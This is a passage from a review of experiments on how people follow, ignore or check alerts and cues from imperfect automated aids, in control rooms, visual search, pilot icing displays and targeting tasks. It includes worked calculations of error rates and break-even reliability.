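PPV < 1 − C/(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)

Subtracting the third line from the first leaves PPV × (hit + miss) − C, so checking beats ignoring the alert when:

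PPV > C/(value of a hit + cost of a miss)

Between these limits, a person should check. Above the range they should follow every alert, and below it ignore every alert. If checking is so burdensome that the lower limit exceeds the upper one, they should never check.

Suppose that in the control room, stopping a real leak is worth 50 points and missing one costs 150. Leaving a sound valve open is worth 5 points, closing it needlessly costs 35, and walking over to inspect it costs 10. The limits are then 10/200, or 5 percent, and 1 − 10/40, or 75 percent. The expected payoff per alert for the original aid from the opening example and for a much better one would be:

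| | PPV 16% | PPV 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Check | 2.2 | 35.5 |
| Follow blindly | −21.4 | 41.5 |
| Ignore | −19.8 | −134.5 |

The operator should check every alert from the original aid and none from the better one. Checking 100 alerts from the better aid would lose 1,000 points and save only 400, by preventing ten false alarms at 40 points each. The operator therefore repeats all of the better aid's false alarms, and h for false alarms rises from 0 to 1.

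The same reasoning applies to silences. The original aid was silent 9,410 times and missed five faults. An operator who checked every silence would lose 94,100 points to catch five faults worth 200 points each. A sensible operator would therefore leave the silences unchecked and commit an omission error every time the aid missed a fault. A high h can result from this kind of calculation as well as from laziness or misplaced trust.

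Assuming that a check reveals the truth often overstates the benefit of checking. If the operator recognised only half of the false alarms after inspecting the valve, the upper limit in the example would drop from 75 to 50 percent.

People may also have some evidence of their own before they decide whether to check. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyses a case in which a control-room operator gets an alert that a container is empty and must decide whether to start cleaning it. Given the costs, the best policy is to start cleaning after every alert, even when the operator suspects that the container still has milk in it, so the operator's judgement then makes no difference to what happens.

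### People who follow all alerts or none

When people can't check alerts, the rule leaves only two policies, following every alert or following none. If 70 percent of alerts are true, someone who follows them all will be right 70 percent of the time. Someone who follows a random 70 percent of them, a habit called probability matching, will be right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

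Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested which of these strategies people use. In a simulated chemical plant, students ordered supplies while an alarm judged the quality of finished containers. In every condition, the alarm flagged 80 percent of the bad containers and 40 percent of the good ones. The experimenters varied how many containers were bad to produce PPVs of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. They gave participants 100 practice trials and then showed them the alarm's actual error counts.

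In the first of four experiments, 56 students had no way to check. Their average response rates looked a lot like probability matching, at about 16 percent for the lowest PPV and close to 100 percent for the two highest. Individually, most of them did something else. Manzey and colleagues called a strategy extreme if someone gave the same response to at least 90 percent of alarms, and 35 of the 56 did so in the second half of the experiment:

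| PPV | Followed nearly all alarms | Ignored nearly all alarms | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30 or 50% | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| 70 or 90% | 16 | 0 | 5 |

A smooth slope like Schuler's 0.74 can therefore come from individuals who switch abruptly between ignoring alerts and following them. An average h of 0.30 for false alarms might likewise mean that everyone repeats three in ten of them, or that three people in ten repeat them all. Training everyone slightly better would be a reasonable response to the first case but a poor one to the second.

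The other three experiments let participants check. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order supplies, and it always showed whether the alarm was true. Participants almost never ignored alarms in these experiments. Checking was the most common response at every PPV from 10 to 70 percent, but at 90 percent, following the alarm without checking was more common. As a result, participants responded correctly to 98 percent of alarms when nine in ten were false and to 87 percent when nine in ten were true. The second group would have been correct 90 percent of the time if they had followed every alarm.

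Manzey and colleagues describe the frequent checking at low PPVs as "over-checking" that may waste effort, but it seems to have lost participants few points. In the three conditions with PPVs of 50 percent or less, participants who could check completed about 14 fewer orders per block than those who couldn't, a loss of 21 points. These conditions had about 47 alarms per block, so if participants checked about that often, each check lost them a little under half a point. A right decision was worth four points more than a wrong one. By Yang's rule, checking therefore gained more points than it lost at any PPV between about 11 and 89 percent, and at 10 percent the gain nearly matched the loss. This estimate is rough because different people took part in the two experiments.

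Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds reduced checking slightly, and adding a third task reduced it more. With the third task, participants followed most alarms without checking when the PPV was 70 percent, and three of the 12 ignored nearly all alarms when it was 10 percent. The rule predicts this, since a busier person gives up more by stopping to check.

### Learning an unfamiliar aid

Participants in that study knew how accurate the alarm was, but those in Schuler's own experiment had to find out. The 125 students, 25 in each of five conditions, used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross-hair while an aid announced whether a threat was present. They could switch to another screen and look for a human figure in four images, but they couldn't track the circle while doing so. Each of the 100 trials lasted ten seconds, and participants learned afterwards whether they had been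 right.

This aid also had a fixed hit rate of 80 percent and false alarm rate of 40 percent, while threats appeared in 10 to 50 percent of trials, depending on the condition. Overall reliability ranged only from 62 to 70 percent, but PPV ranged from 18 to 67 percent. The table compares the first 25 trials with the last 25. The final column estimates how many false alerts people followed without checking by the end, assuming that people who didn't check couldn't tell which alerts were false.

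| PPV | Alerts followed blindly, first → last quarter | Alerts ignored unchecked | Alerts checked | False alerts followed blindly, per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 66% → 59% | 5 |
| 33% | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 63% → 54% | 12 |
| 46% | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 85% → 65% | 16 |
| 57% | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 65% → 40% | 23 |
| 67% | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 65% → 44% | 18 |

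At first, people followed alerts without checking them at fairly similar rates, but the rates diverged as people learned how reliable their alerts were. By the end, people with the most reliable alerts followed over half of them without checking, so their h for false alarms was at least 0.54, compared with at least 0.06 for people with the least reliable alerts. Raising PPV from 18 to 57 percent led to more commission errors per alert, because it halved the share of alerts that were false but people followed alerts without checking almost nine times as often. Between 57 and 67 percent, the rate of following without checking levelled off and the number of errors fell.

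Checking usually led to the correct response, but not always. If blind responses had been the only source of error, participants in the last quarter would have responded correctly to between 73 and 89 percent of alerts, depending on the condition. They actually scored about three to six percentage points lower, which implies that they got roughly 4 to 9 percent of checked alerts wrong, even though the images always showed the truth. Perhaps some ran out of time.

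To apply Yang's rule, Schuler estimated C from the tracking task. Participants scored 3.97 fewer tracking points on trials when they checked, and a correct answer about a threat was worth at most 5 points. These values put the lower limit for checking at 79 percent and the upper limit at 21 percent. No PPV can meet both limits, so under the rule participants should never have checked. They should have followed every alert when PPV was above 50 percent and ignored every alert when it was below.

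Schuler concludes that people moved towards this policy, and in four conditions they did. In the 46 percent condition they should have learned to ignore alerts, but they followed more of them. Many people kept checking throughout. In the first quarter 59 of the 125 checked at least 90 percent of alerts, and in the last quarter 45 still did. Checking may have been less irrational than the rule implies, because the estimate of C, the points lost by checking, compares trials on which people chose to check with trials on which they chose not to. If weaker trackers checked more often, part of the 3.97-point estimate reflects their weaker tracking rather than the effect of checking. If the true loss was below 2.5 points, checking would have been worthwhile at some PPVs.

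The total scores are inconclusive. The two groups with the least trustworthy alerts scored highest, but they also saw the fewest threats, so they had fewer chances to lose points for reporting one slowly.

Participants in these experiments could learn how reliable the alerts were because the aid's accuracy stayed constant and they got regular feedback. Macnamara (2026) points out that early research on automation bias used rudimentary systems whose fixed rules always gave the same output for the same input. AI systems adapt to new inputs, and many imitate expert judgement, which Macnamara thinks may make people especially likely to favour their advice.

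### Misses and false alarms

In all five of Schuler's conditions, people followed more of the aid's silences without checking as the session went on. By the last quarter, they did so for 66 percent of silences when negative predictive value (NPV, the share of silences that are correct) was 96 percent, and for 40 percent when it was 75 percent. People were therefore most exposed to omission errors when the aid rarely missed anything. Schuler and Yang (2023), in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, had found the same increase over the session in a 41-person experiment with a single level of reliability.

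People may nevertheless react more strongly to misses than to false alarms. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010), also in a simulated chemical plant, in which PPV had to fall from 90 to 70 percent to reduce blind following of alerts by about 25 percent, while a fall in NPV from 98 to 93 percent reduced blind following of silences by the same amount. In the 2014 experiment with eight-second checks, the same fall in NPV raised the share of silences that people checked from almost none to about 40 percent. Participants lost the same number of points for either error. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical-plant story may have made misses seem more dangerous, or that people find it easier to forgive themselves for obeying an alarm than for ignoring one.

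The apparent size of the difference depends on how it is measured. A fall in NPV from 98 to 93 percent is only five percentage points, but it makes the share of silences that are wrong 3.5 times as large, rising from 2 to 7 percent. A fall in PPV from 90 to 70 percent triples the share of alerts that are wrong, from 10 to 30 percent. If people notice proportional changes in how often the aid errs, the two responses are about equally strong. Under Yang's rule, however, absolute error rates matter, so if misses and false alarms carry equal penalties, a 7 percent chance of a miss justifies less checking than a 10 percent chance of a false alarm.

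In the 2014 experiments, the experimenters lowered NPV by raising the share of bad containers from 5 to 18 percent, so participants may have checked more because there was more to find. Across all of Schuler's 22 studies, the slopes for blindly following alerts and silences did not differ reliably (p = 0.37), and the checking slopes differed only marginally (p = 0.08). Those studies include the two Berlin experiments, so the pooled result is not independent support for them.

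False alarms may also affect what people do when the aid is silent. In Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), participants' responses to alerts depended on PPV but not NPV, while their responses to silences depended on both. An aid that raises many false alarms could therefore make people more watchful for its misses. Manzey and colleagues saw no clear sign of this effect, though they hadn't designed their experiments to detect it.

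Whether people take extra care to catch misses also seems to depend on how much time they have. When Manzey and colleagues lowered the negative predictive value (the share of silences that are correct) from 98 to 93 percent, participants checked about 40 percent of silences without a third task, but only about 9 percent with one.

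## Visual-search experiments with cues that direct attention

An aid at the earliest stage of automation, information acquisition, only directs people's attention to part of a scene. They must still decide what they are looking at, whereas an alarm indicates whether something is wrong. Such an aid's errors might seem easy to catch because the object is in plain view.

In one experiment, 24 people searched for a target among 10, 20 or 30 distractors. They worked in three groups of eight, with aids that were right 50, 70 or 90 percent of the time. The aid showed either the target's supposed location or the words "fire" or "no fire". The "fire" cue belongs to a later stage of automation because it recommends an action.

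A location cue that is wrong half the time can still help, because it is far better than chance when there are 21 objects to choose from. Suppose a searcher looks at the cued object first, then at the others one by one, and always recognises the target. With N objects and a cue of reliability r, the searcher inspects 1 + (1 − r)N/2 objects on average, compared with (N + 1)/2 without a cue.

| Distractors | No cue | 50% reliable | 70% reliable | 90% reliable |
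|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 3.75 | 2.65 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 11 | 6.25 | 4.15 | 2.05 |
| 30 | 16 | 8.75 | 5.65 | 2.55 |

Setting the two expressions equal gives a break-even reliability of 1/N, or about 5 percent with 20 distractors. A wrong cue adds only half an inspection to this person's search on average, and never more than one. The "fire" cue, by contrast, has only two possible values. If it is wrong equally often whether or not firing is correct, then at 50 percent reliability it is no more informative than a coin toss.

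If the groups with less reliable aids were less accurate, over-reliance would be a plausible explanation, but overall accuracy couldn't confirm it because it combines trials on which the aid was right with trials on which it was wrong. For example, a group with a 90 percent reliable aid could be right on 90 percent of trials by repeating every one of the aid's errors and making none of its own (h = 1, e = 0), or by catching every one and erring on 11 percent of the other trials (h = 0, e = 0.11). With a 50 percent reliable aid, the same accuracy would mean that h was at most 0.20.

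Comparing the three groups wouldn't solve this problem. If h were 0.30 and e were 0.05 in every group, accuracy would still fall from 92.5 to 87.5 to 82.5 percent as reliability fell, because the aid would make more errors for people to repeat. The groups are also so small, at eight people each, that one person switching from ignoring the aid to following it would change a group's h by more than 12 percentage points.

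### A large experiment that pooled its trials

In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) tested 645 people without medical training. Participants looked for cancers in 200 mammograms, 12 of which had a cancer pasted in. Six of the seven groups saw red boxes marking suspicious areas. The boxes marked 33, 67 or 83 percent of the cancers, depending on the group. Participants missed fewer cancers when the boxes marked more of them, but no aided group's miss rate differed significantly from the unaided group's.

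These percentages are hit rates, and the three aids differed much less in overall accuracy. They were right on 72.5, 74.5 and 75.5 percent of all 200 images. Each aid also put a false box on 47 of the 188 healthy mammograms. Even with the best aid, only 10 of 58 boxes marked a cancer, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 17 percent.

Telling some groups in advance what share of cancers the boxes would mark increased false alarms in the 33 and 67 percent conditions but not in the 83 percent condition. Kunar and colleagues suggest that the information may have led to overtrust, though they also consider that people who knew the aid was poor may have used it too little. Their analysis doesn't separate misses on images with a correct box from misses on images with a wrong one. In the 83 percent condition, each participant saw only one cancer image with a box in the wrong place, so an individual's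 h would be based on a single trial.

### An arrow that people followed to the wrong object

Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, did separate the trials. Fifty-six students wore an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view of the real world. They studied a picture of an object made of coloured toy blocks for five seconds, then looked for it among 48 similar objects around a room. They searched unaided and with each of three cues:

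- an arrow that always pointed towards the object, however they turned their heads
- a small map of the room with the object marked
- an icon, which was a picture of the object that stayed in view

The cues were always right for half of the students and wrong for the others on two of the 12 trials with each cue. The experimenters warned the second group that this could happen. On the wrong-cue trials, the target was not in the room, and the arrow and map led to a lookalike that differed in two features, such as colour and shape. The correct response was to select a plain blue block, which meant "not present".

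When it was right, the arrow was the best cue, saving about ten seconds per search compared with no cue, while the icon made people slower. When the arrow was wrong, people answered correctly on only 13 percent of trials, about seven of the 56. Results with the map were almost identical. The table gives the figures for the arrow and icon in the group with imperfect cues. Its errors and joint accuracy are calculated from the published percentages.

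| | Arrow | Icon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the cue was right | 89% | 80% |
| Correct when the cue was wrong | 13% | 43% |
| Conditional error rate, h | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Errors per 100 trials, cue right | 9.2 | 16.7 |
| Errors per 100 trials, cue wrong | 14.5 | 9.5 |
| Joint accuracy | 76% | 74% |

Both cues were 83 percent reliable, but h was much higher for the arrow than for the icon. Warden and colleagues see this as a case of the lumberjack effect. Overall accuracy was still slightly higher with the arrow, and both cues improved on the unaided accuracy of about 65 percent. If h and e stayed the same at other levels of reliability, the icon would give better accuracy than the arrow below about 77 percent reliability, and the arrow would be worse than no cue below about 68 percent.

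However, the comparison somewhat favors the icon. On wrong-cue trials, the icon still showed the object participants had studied. It didn't direct them to the lookalike, and it gave them the picture they needed to reject it, whereas people using the arrow had to rely on memory. Part of the difference in h may therefore come from having the picture available rather than from being less inclined to follow the icon.

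The arrow may not account for all of the 0.87 either. Warden and colleagues use the unaided error rate, which they put at about 30 percent, to estimate how many errors people would have made without the arrow. But that rate covers unaided trials in general, while wrong cues appeared only on trials where a lookalike replaced the target. People searching those trials unaided may also have chosen the lookalike quite often, so a fair control would be the unaided error rate on those same trials.

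Response times give some support to the idea that people followed the cues blindly. People who chose the lookalike marked by the arrow took about 11 seconds on average, about as long as when the cues were always right. Those who correctly rejected it took about 41 seconds. The difference is partly due to the task, since someone who rejects the cued object may search the rest of the room before deciding that the target is absent.

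"Blind" is also slightly misleading here, because participants could select an object only by looking straight at it, so they had seen the evidence against the arrow. Some may not have compared the object carefully with the picture they remembered, and others may have made the comparison and got it wrong. In the formula h = b + cq, those mistakes belong to cq, the errors people make after checking.

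### How a wrong cue makes people miss a target

The wrong-cue trials in that experiment had no target, so the arrow caused errors by leading people to accept the wrong object. When the target is elsewhere in the scene, a wrong cue can also draw the search away from it.

Kunar and Watson (2023) explain this in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* with a priority map, a model in which attention goes first to whatever stands out most. A red box on a mammogram stands out, so people look there first. If they find nothing, they move to the next most promising area and continue until they find a target or decide to stop. A wrong box does little harm if people search the rest of the image as thoroughly as they would have without it.

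Kunar and Watson describe an earlier experiment in which untrained readers missed more cancers when the aid was wrong than readers who never had an aid. The aid's errors included marking a healthy area and marking nothing. This comparison with unaided readers, which the headset experiment lacked, suggests that the aid itself caused some of the misses.

One explanation is that people stop searching too soon. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024) tested this with a difficult search task in which a red circle sometimes marked an object. In one condition the circle usually marked the target when there was one, and in another it was a poor guide. A control condition had no circles. False circles led people to miss more targets and to give up sooner on trials without a target, but only when the circle was usually right. As with the alarms, a more reliable cue made people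 more vulnerable to its errors.

Checking the cue does not prevent this kind of error. An operator who doubts an alarm can look at the gauge to find out whether it is right. A searcher who looks inside a red box can discover that the box is wrong but still not know where else in the image the target is. So someone could correctly reject every false box and still have a high h for missed targets.

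A wrong cue can mislead people even when there is nothing plausible at the location it marks. Warden, Dawkins and Johnson (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing*, showed people a wide virtual landscape through a headset. In the imperfect condition, 17 percent of cues marked an empty spot while the target was elsewhere. People made more errors on these trials than when the cue was right. Some trials combined an arrow showing the general direction with a cue marking the exact place, and when the cues were wrong, both indicated the same wrong location. Wrong cues impaired performance by a similar amount whether people saw one cue or two.

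Part of the effect may not involve trust. In *Expectation-driven gain modulation of preparatory spatial attention* (2026), a symbol correctly cued the target's location on 75 percent of trials, and the objects then appeared for only 75 milliseconds. People did worse when the cue was wrong, even though they had too little time for a deliberate search. The difference between correct and wrong cues was larger when people expected a crowded display. *Probabilistic tuning of attentional templates* (2026) compared cues that were 50 and 70 percent reliable and found that correct cues helped more at 70 percent, but this result depended on which data the researchers excluded. Neither study used an automated aid.

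There is less direct evidence about where professionals look after a wrong cue. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) recorded the eye movements of three radiologists reading chest X-rays marked with boxes like those an AI system would draw, but its main analysis covered only correct boxes.

### Whether early-stage aids are safe when they fail

People can repeat most of an aid's errors even when it only directs their attention and leaves the decision to them. In the headset experiment, they repeated 87 percent of the arrow's errors, although the object was in front of them and they knew the arrow could be wrong. This doesn't show that aids that direct attention are more dangerous than aids that recommend an action, because that comparison requires testing both in the same task.

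Correct cues can also cause errors. Warden and colleagues describe an experiment by Yeh and Wickens (2001) in which soldiers looked for targets with an 85 percent reliable cue, shown either on a hand-held display or as an arrow in a headset. The headset arrow helped more when it was right and did more harm when it marked something that was not a target. It also made soldiers less likely to notice other, more important threats that were uncued. Missing such a threat wouldn't count towards h if the cue had correctly marked its own target.

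Warnings help to some extent. Kunar and Watson first warned participants that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly, but this made no difference. When half of the images contained a target, a stronger warning with explicit instructions about using the boxes reduced false alarms and the misses that wrong boxes caused, and people still benefited from correct boxes. When only a tenth contained a target, which is still more than in cancer screening, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

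Showing the cue later may work better. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), participants who searched each mammogram before the boxes appeared missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the boxes from the start, without making more false alarms. They had already looked at the rest of the image by the time a wrong box appeared.

*Errors in visual search* (2025) tested a cue that highlighted every possible target instead of singling out one. This is a lower level of automation at the same stage, like a display that shows all nearby aircraft instead of picking out the most likely threat. People missed fewer faint targets with the cue, and it could not send them to the wrong item. But they still had to inspect all of the items, and the same kind of highlighting had slowed searches in the researchers' earlier work.

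## Experiments comparing a diagnosis with a recommended action

To test whether a wrong recommendation does more harm than a wrong diagnosis, researchers need to give comparable people the same task and equally reliable aids that differ only in whether they show what is wrong or what to do about it. Three experiments between 1990 and 2007 did roughly this, and they were the original evidence for the claim that later stages of automation are riskier. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled experiments of this kind in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and found the same tendency.

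The earliest of these experiments, *Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990), had participants identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task and decide whether to engage them. One group saw each aircraft's status, another saw a recommendation, and a third saw both. The aid was sometimes wrong. According to later researchers' summaries, its errors harmed performance more when people had a recommendation than when they had only the status display. The summaries don't give the size of this difference, so they don't provide a value for the conditional error rate, h.

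### Wing ice and tail ice

Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back. Either can stall, meaning it stops producing enough lift. The pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but from a tailplane stall by raising the nose and retracting the flaps. Because these remedies are nearly opposite, treating one kind of stall as the other makes the situation worse.

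Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, describe a program to help pilots deal with icing. Its software estimates how ice is affecting the aircraft, and the cockpit interface can use that estimate at any stage of automation. A strip across the pilot's field of view draws attention to the onset of icing. A status display shows where the ice is, and a command display recommends a response. At the last stage, the flight controls automatically keep the aircraft within safe limits.

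*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared the status and command displays. Of 27 commercial pilots, nine used each display and nine used neither. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator: eight with wing ice, eight with tailplane ice and four with no ice. The simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls that real icing causes, so pilots had some evidence of icing besides the displays. The displayed information was right 70 percent of the time. If that means 14 of the 20 approaches, each pilot with a display saw wrong information on six approaches, for a total of 54 in each display group.

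Bragg and colleagues give the stall rates for the two displays combined:

| | Approaches with a stall |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30.0% |
| Aid right | 18.1% |
| Aid wrong | 88.9% |

Counting a stall as an error, m is 0.70, e is 0.18 and h is 0.89. At 70 percent reliability, pilots with an aid would have stalled on about 39 percent of approaches, compared with 30 percent for pilots without one. The break-even formula gives a reliability of about 83 percent, so these aids were not reliable enough to reduce stalls overall.

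The 30 percent stall rate for unaided pilots probably understates how often they stalled on icy approaches, because it seems to include approaches without ice. Nine pilots flying 20 approaches each make 180 approaches, and 30 percent of 180 is exactly 54 stalls. Thirty percent of the 144 icy approaches would be 43.2 stalls, which is not a whole number. If all 54 stalls happened in ice, unaided pilots stalled on 37.5 percent of icy approaches, and wrong information about ice raised the stall rate by about 51 percentage points rather than 59.

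The published stall rates combine the two displays, but they still limit how much the displays' effects could have differed. If both groups saw the same number of wrong displays, 88.9 percent is the average of their stall rates. The rate after wrong commands can't have exceeded 100 percent, so the rate after wrong diagnoses was at least 77.8 percent. Giving a wrong command instead of a wrong diagnosis therefore added at most 22 points to the stall rate, while a wrong diagnosis alone added at least 48 points to the unaided rate, or 40 if only icy approaches count.

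Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was especially harmful with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. But most of the harm, measured in stalls, came from wrong information on either display, so replacing the command display with the status display would have removed only a small part of it.

The comparison between displays also includes few people. In a group of nine, if one pilot who never stalls after wrong information were replaced by one who always does, the group's stall rate would rise by 11 percentage points. But the participants were commercial pilots doing something close to their own work, which is rare in this research. Only four of the 18 studies in the pooled analysis included anyone other than students, according to Jamieson and Skraaning, who question how far such findings apply to complex workplaces.

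### Choosing targets with a 60 or 80 percent reliable aid

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied the automation's reliability as well as its stage. Eighteen participants chose which enemy unit to attack and which friendly unit should attack it. They worked unaided, with information automation that organised the relevant facts, or with one of three levels of decision automation. The lowest level listed possible pairings, and the highest showed only the best one. The aids were right 60 or 80 percent of the time.

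People were faster with correct automation than unaided. When the 80 percent reliable aids were wrong, accuracy fell more with all three levels of decision automation than with information automation. When the 60 percent reliable aids were wrong, accuracy fell with both kinds of automation.

The difference between the stages was clear when the aid was 80 percent reliable but not when it was 60 percent reliable. This does not establish the broader claim that wrong advice does more harm when it comes from a more reliable aid. Wrong information also reduced accuracy at 60 percent reliability, so people were not simply ignoring the poorer aid.

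The 80 percent reliable aid made half as many errors as the less reliable one, so its errors would cause more wrong decisions in total only if each was more than twice as likely to cause one.

The table below compares how much wrong output raised errors above the unaided level in the three experiments. The icing figures are the limits worked out above, which assume that wrong commands caused at least as many stalls as wrong diagnoses. The other rows give only the direction of the result, and the first of these comes from secondary accounts.

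| Experiment | Aid reliability | Added error, wrong information or diagnosis | Added error, wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury, aircraft identification | Imperfect | Smaller | Larger |
| Sarter and Schroeder, stalls in icing | 70% | 48 to 59 points | 59 to 70 points |
| Rovira and colleagues, targeting | 80% | Smaller | Larger |
| Rovira and colleagues, targeting | 60% | Accuracy fell | Accuracy fell |

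The experiments show that wrong recommendations can do more harm than wrong diagnoses, but they don't establish how much more in general. An average across the rows would have little meaning, even if every cell had a number, because stalls and poor targeting decisions are different kinds of error.

### What a recommendation may take away

According to Bragg and colleagues, a command display saves the crew "the cognitive step from diagnosis to action selection". This is its main benefit, but it may also explain the added harm when the display is wrong. If a display shows ice on the tailplane, the pilot still has to work out what to do, and may notice in the process that the controls feel normal and the airframe is shaking, which suggests that the ice is on the wing. If the display shows only the recommended response, the pilot can carry it out without thinking about where the ice is.

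*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), a paper on AI support for pilots, cites research that traces inappropriate reliance to the way many AI systems centre on recommendations. It contrasts "backward" support, in which a person starts from a proposed answer and works back to the reasons for it, with "forward" support, which helps the person reason from the situation towards a decision.

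A recommendation may also make the evidence against it harder to find. In the control room, an operator given a diagnosis of a leak in the cooling line knows which readings to check. An instruction to close valve 12 could follow from a leak, a pressure surge or a fault further along the line, so an operator who wants to verify it may not know which gauge to look at. Checking then takes longer, and the alarm experiments showed that people check less when checking takes more time or effort.

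These two explanations suggest different remedies. If people miss errors because the evidence is hidden, adding the diagnosis to the recommendation should help. If they miss errors because they no longer need to assess the situation, they may not read the added diagnosis. Crocoll and Coury's third group had both the status display and the recommendation, so its results can help distinguish between the explanations. If its members caught errors as well as the status group did, hidden evidence would be the better explanation. If they did as badly as the recommendation group, the recommendation must have discouraged them from using evidence that was in front of them.

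The icing experiment can't separate the two explanations. According to Bragg and colleagues, one group of pilots saw where the ice was and the other saw the appropriate response. The pilots who saw the response therefore had less need to diagnose the problem and also less information for diagnosing it.

Display errors did more harm in unfamiliar icing, which suggests that pilots' own assessments matter, since people who can't recognise a condition can't easily tell that a display has misidentified it. Bragg and colleagues also report a survey of regional airline pilots in which 93 percent of 386 respondents relied mainly on looking for ice. Pilots can't see the tailplane from the cockpit, and the survey found gaps and misconceptions in their knowledge of icing. Some pilots in the experiment may have followed the displays because they had no better information, rather than because a recommendation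 had made them stop thinking.

In Rovira and colleagues' experiment, even the lowest level of decision automation, which left several options open, did more harm than information automation when the 80 percent reliable aid was wrong. So an aid can do this added harm without giving people a single answer. But a list of options, like a single recommendation, can leave out the reasons behind it, and people may rely on it instead of searching for themselves, so the result fits both explanations.

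A recommendation can be wrong even when the diagnosis behind it is correct. Suppose the control-room aid correctly reports a 40 percent chance of a leak. Whether to close the valve also depends on how bad an unnecessary closure would be compared with a leak, and the operator may reasonably disagree with the judgment built into the aid's recommendation. Two aids with the same diagnostic accuracy can therefore differ in how often their users consider them wrong. This complicates comparisons between stages in medicine or plant control, though probably not in the icing experiment, where each location of ice had its own response.

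### Fewer chances to catch an error

Recommendations could produce more errors than diagnoses even if people trusted and checked both equally. Someone given a wrong diagnosis might catch the error when reading it or later when choosing a response, while someone given a wrong recommendation has only one chance to catch it before acting.

If people catch 30 percent of the remaining errors at each chance, 70 percent of wrong recommendations lead to wrong actions, but only 49 percent of wrong diagnoses do, because people have two chances to catch them (0.7 × 0.7). An experimenter who measured only the final action might mistake this difference for greater trust in recommendations, even though people were equally careful at every step.

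The icing results limit how large such an effect could be. Pilots with wrong diagnoses stalled at least 78 percent as often as pilots with wrong commands, so an extra chance to catch errors could have prevented at most 22 percent of the stalls that would otherwise have occurred. It is also unclear why choosing a response would reveal that the diagnosis was wrong. A pilot who believes the tailplane is iced learns nothing about where the ice is by recalling the procedure for tailplane ice. The extra step may help mainly by giving the pilot time to notice how the aircraft is shaking.

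Some pilots who accepted a wrong diagnosis may have avoided a stall because they also confused the two remedies, which are nearly opposite. If pilots confused the remedies 15 percent of the time, they would avoid 15 percent of the wrong actions that follow from wrong diagnoses, but they would also respond wrongly to 15 percent of correct diagnoses. Confusion should therefore give the command display an advantage over the diagnostic display when both are right that is about as large as its disadvantage when both are wrong. In their summary, Sarter and Schroeder mention improvements with both displays when they were right, but single out the command display for worse performance when it was wrong. This is some evidence against confusion as the whole explanation. A proper test would compare the two displays' stall rates separately for correct and incorrect advice.

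Rovira and colleagues' results are harder to explain by the number of steps alone. People usually become more careful with less reliable aids. Suppose they caught 30 percent of errors at each chance with the 80 percent reliable aid and 50 percent with the 60 percent reliable aid:

| Aid reliability | Errors caught at each chance | h with a wrong diagnosis | h with a wrong recommendation | Difference |
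|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.70 | 21 points |
| 60% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 25 points |

The difference between diagnoses and recommendations should then be slightly larger with the less reliable aid, but in the targeting experiment it was clearer with the more reliable one. That result makes more sense if people came to accept the 80 percent reliable recommendations without much thought while continuing to examine the information display.

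Eighteen participants are too few to rule out a difference at 60 percent reliability, so the evidence is not decisive. The calculation also assumes that distrust improves both chances equally. If distrust mainly made people more careful just before acting, the difference between the stages could shrink as reliability fell, even though people treated recommendations and diagnoses alike.

Experimenters could test the explanations more directly by occasionally pausing the task after a recommendation and asking participants what they think is wrong. Participants who have stopped assessing the situation would have no diagnosis or would infer one from the recommendation. If participants gave the right diagnosis but then carried out the wrong action, the problem would lie in the step from diagnosis to action. Recording where participants looked would also separate those who never saw the contrary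 evidence from those who saw it and misjudged it.

### When a recommendation is still worth having

The icing researchers gave somewhat different advice based on the same experiment. Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, whose team included Sarter, recommend choosing the type of display to suit the situation. They think a command display may be better when a pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall, even if it sometimes leads to the wrong action, and a status display may be better when a wrong action would be very serious or the pilot has time to think.

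The joint-accuracy identity shows how reliable a command display has to be. If the two displays are equally reliable, and e and h carry the initials of the status and command displays, commands lead to fewer errors when:

r(eₛ − e꜀) > (1 − r)(h꜀ − hₛ)

The left side is the benefit of commands when they are right, and the right side is their added harm when they are wrong. The table gives the reduction in e that would offset a 20-percentage-point rise in h caused by commands, which is close to the largest rise consistent with the stall rates.

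| Aid reliability | Reduction in e needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 8.6 points |
| 90% | 2.2 points |
| 99% | 0.2 points |

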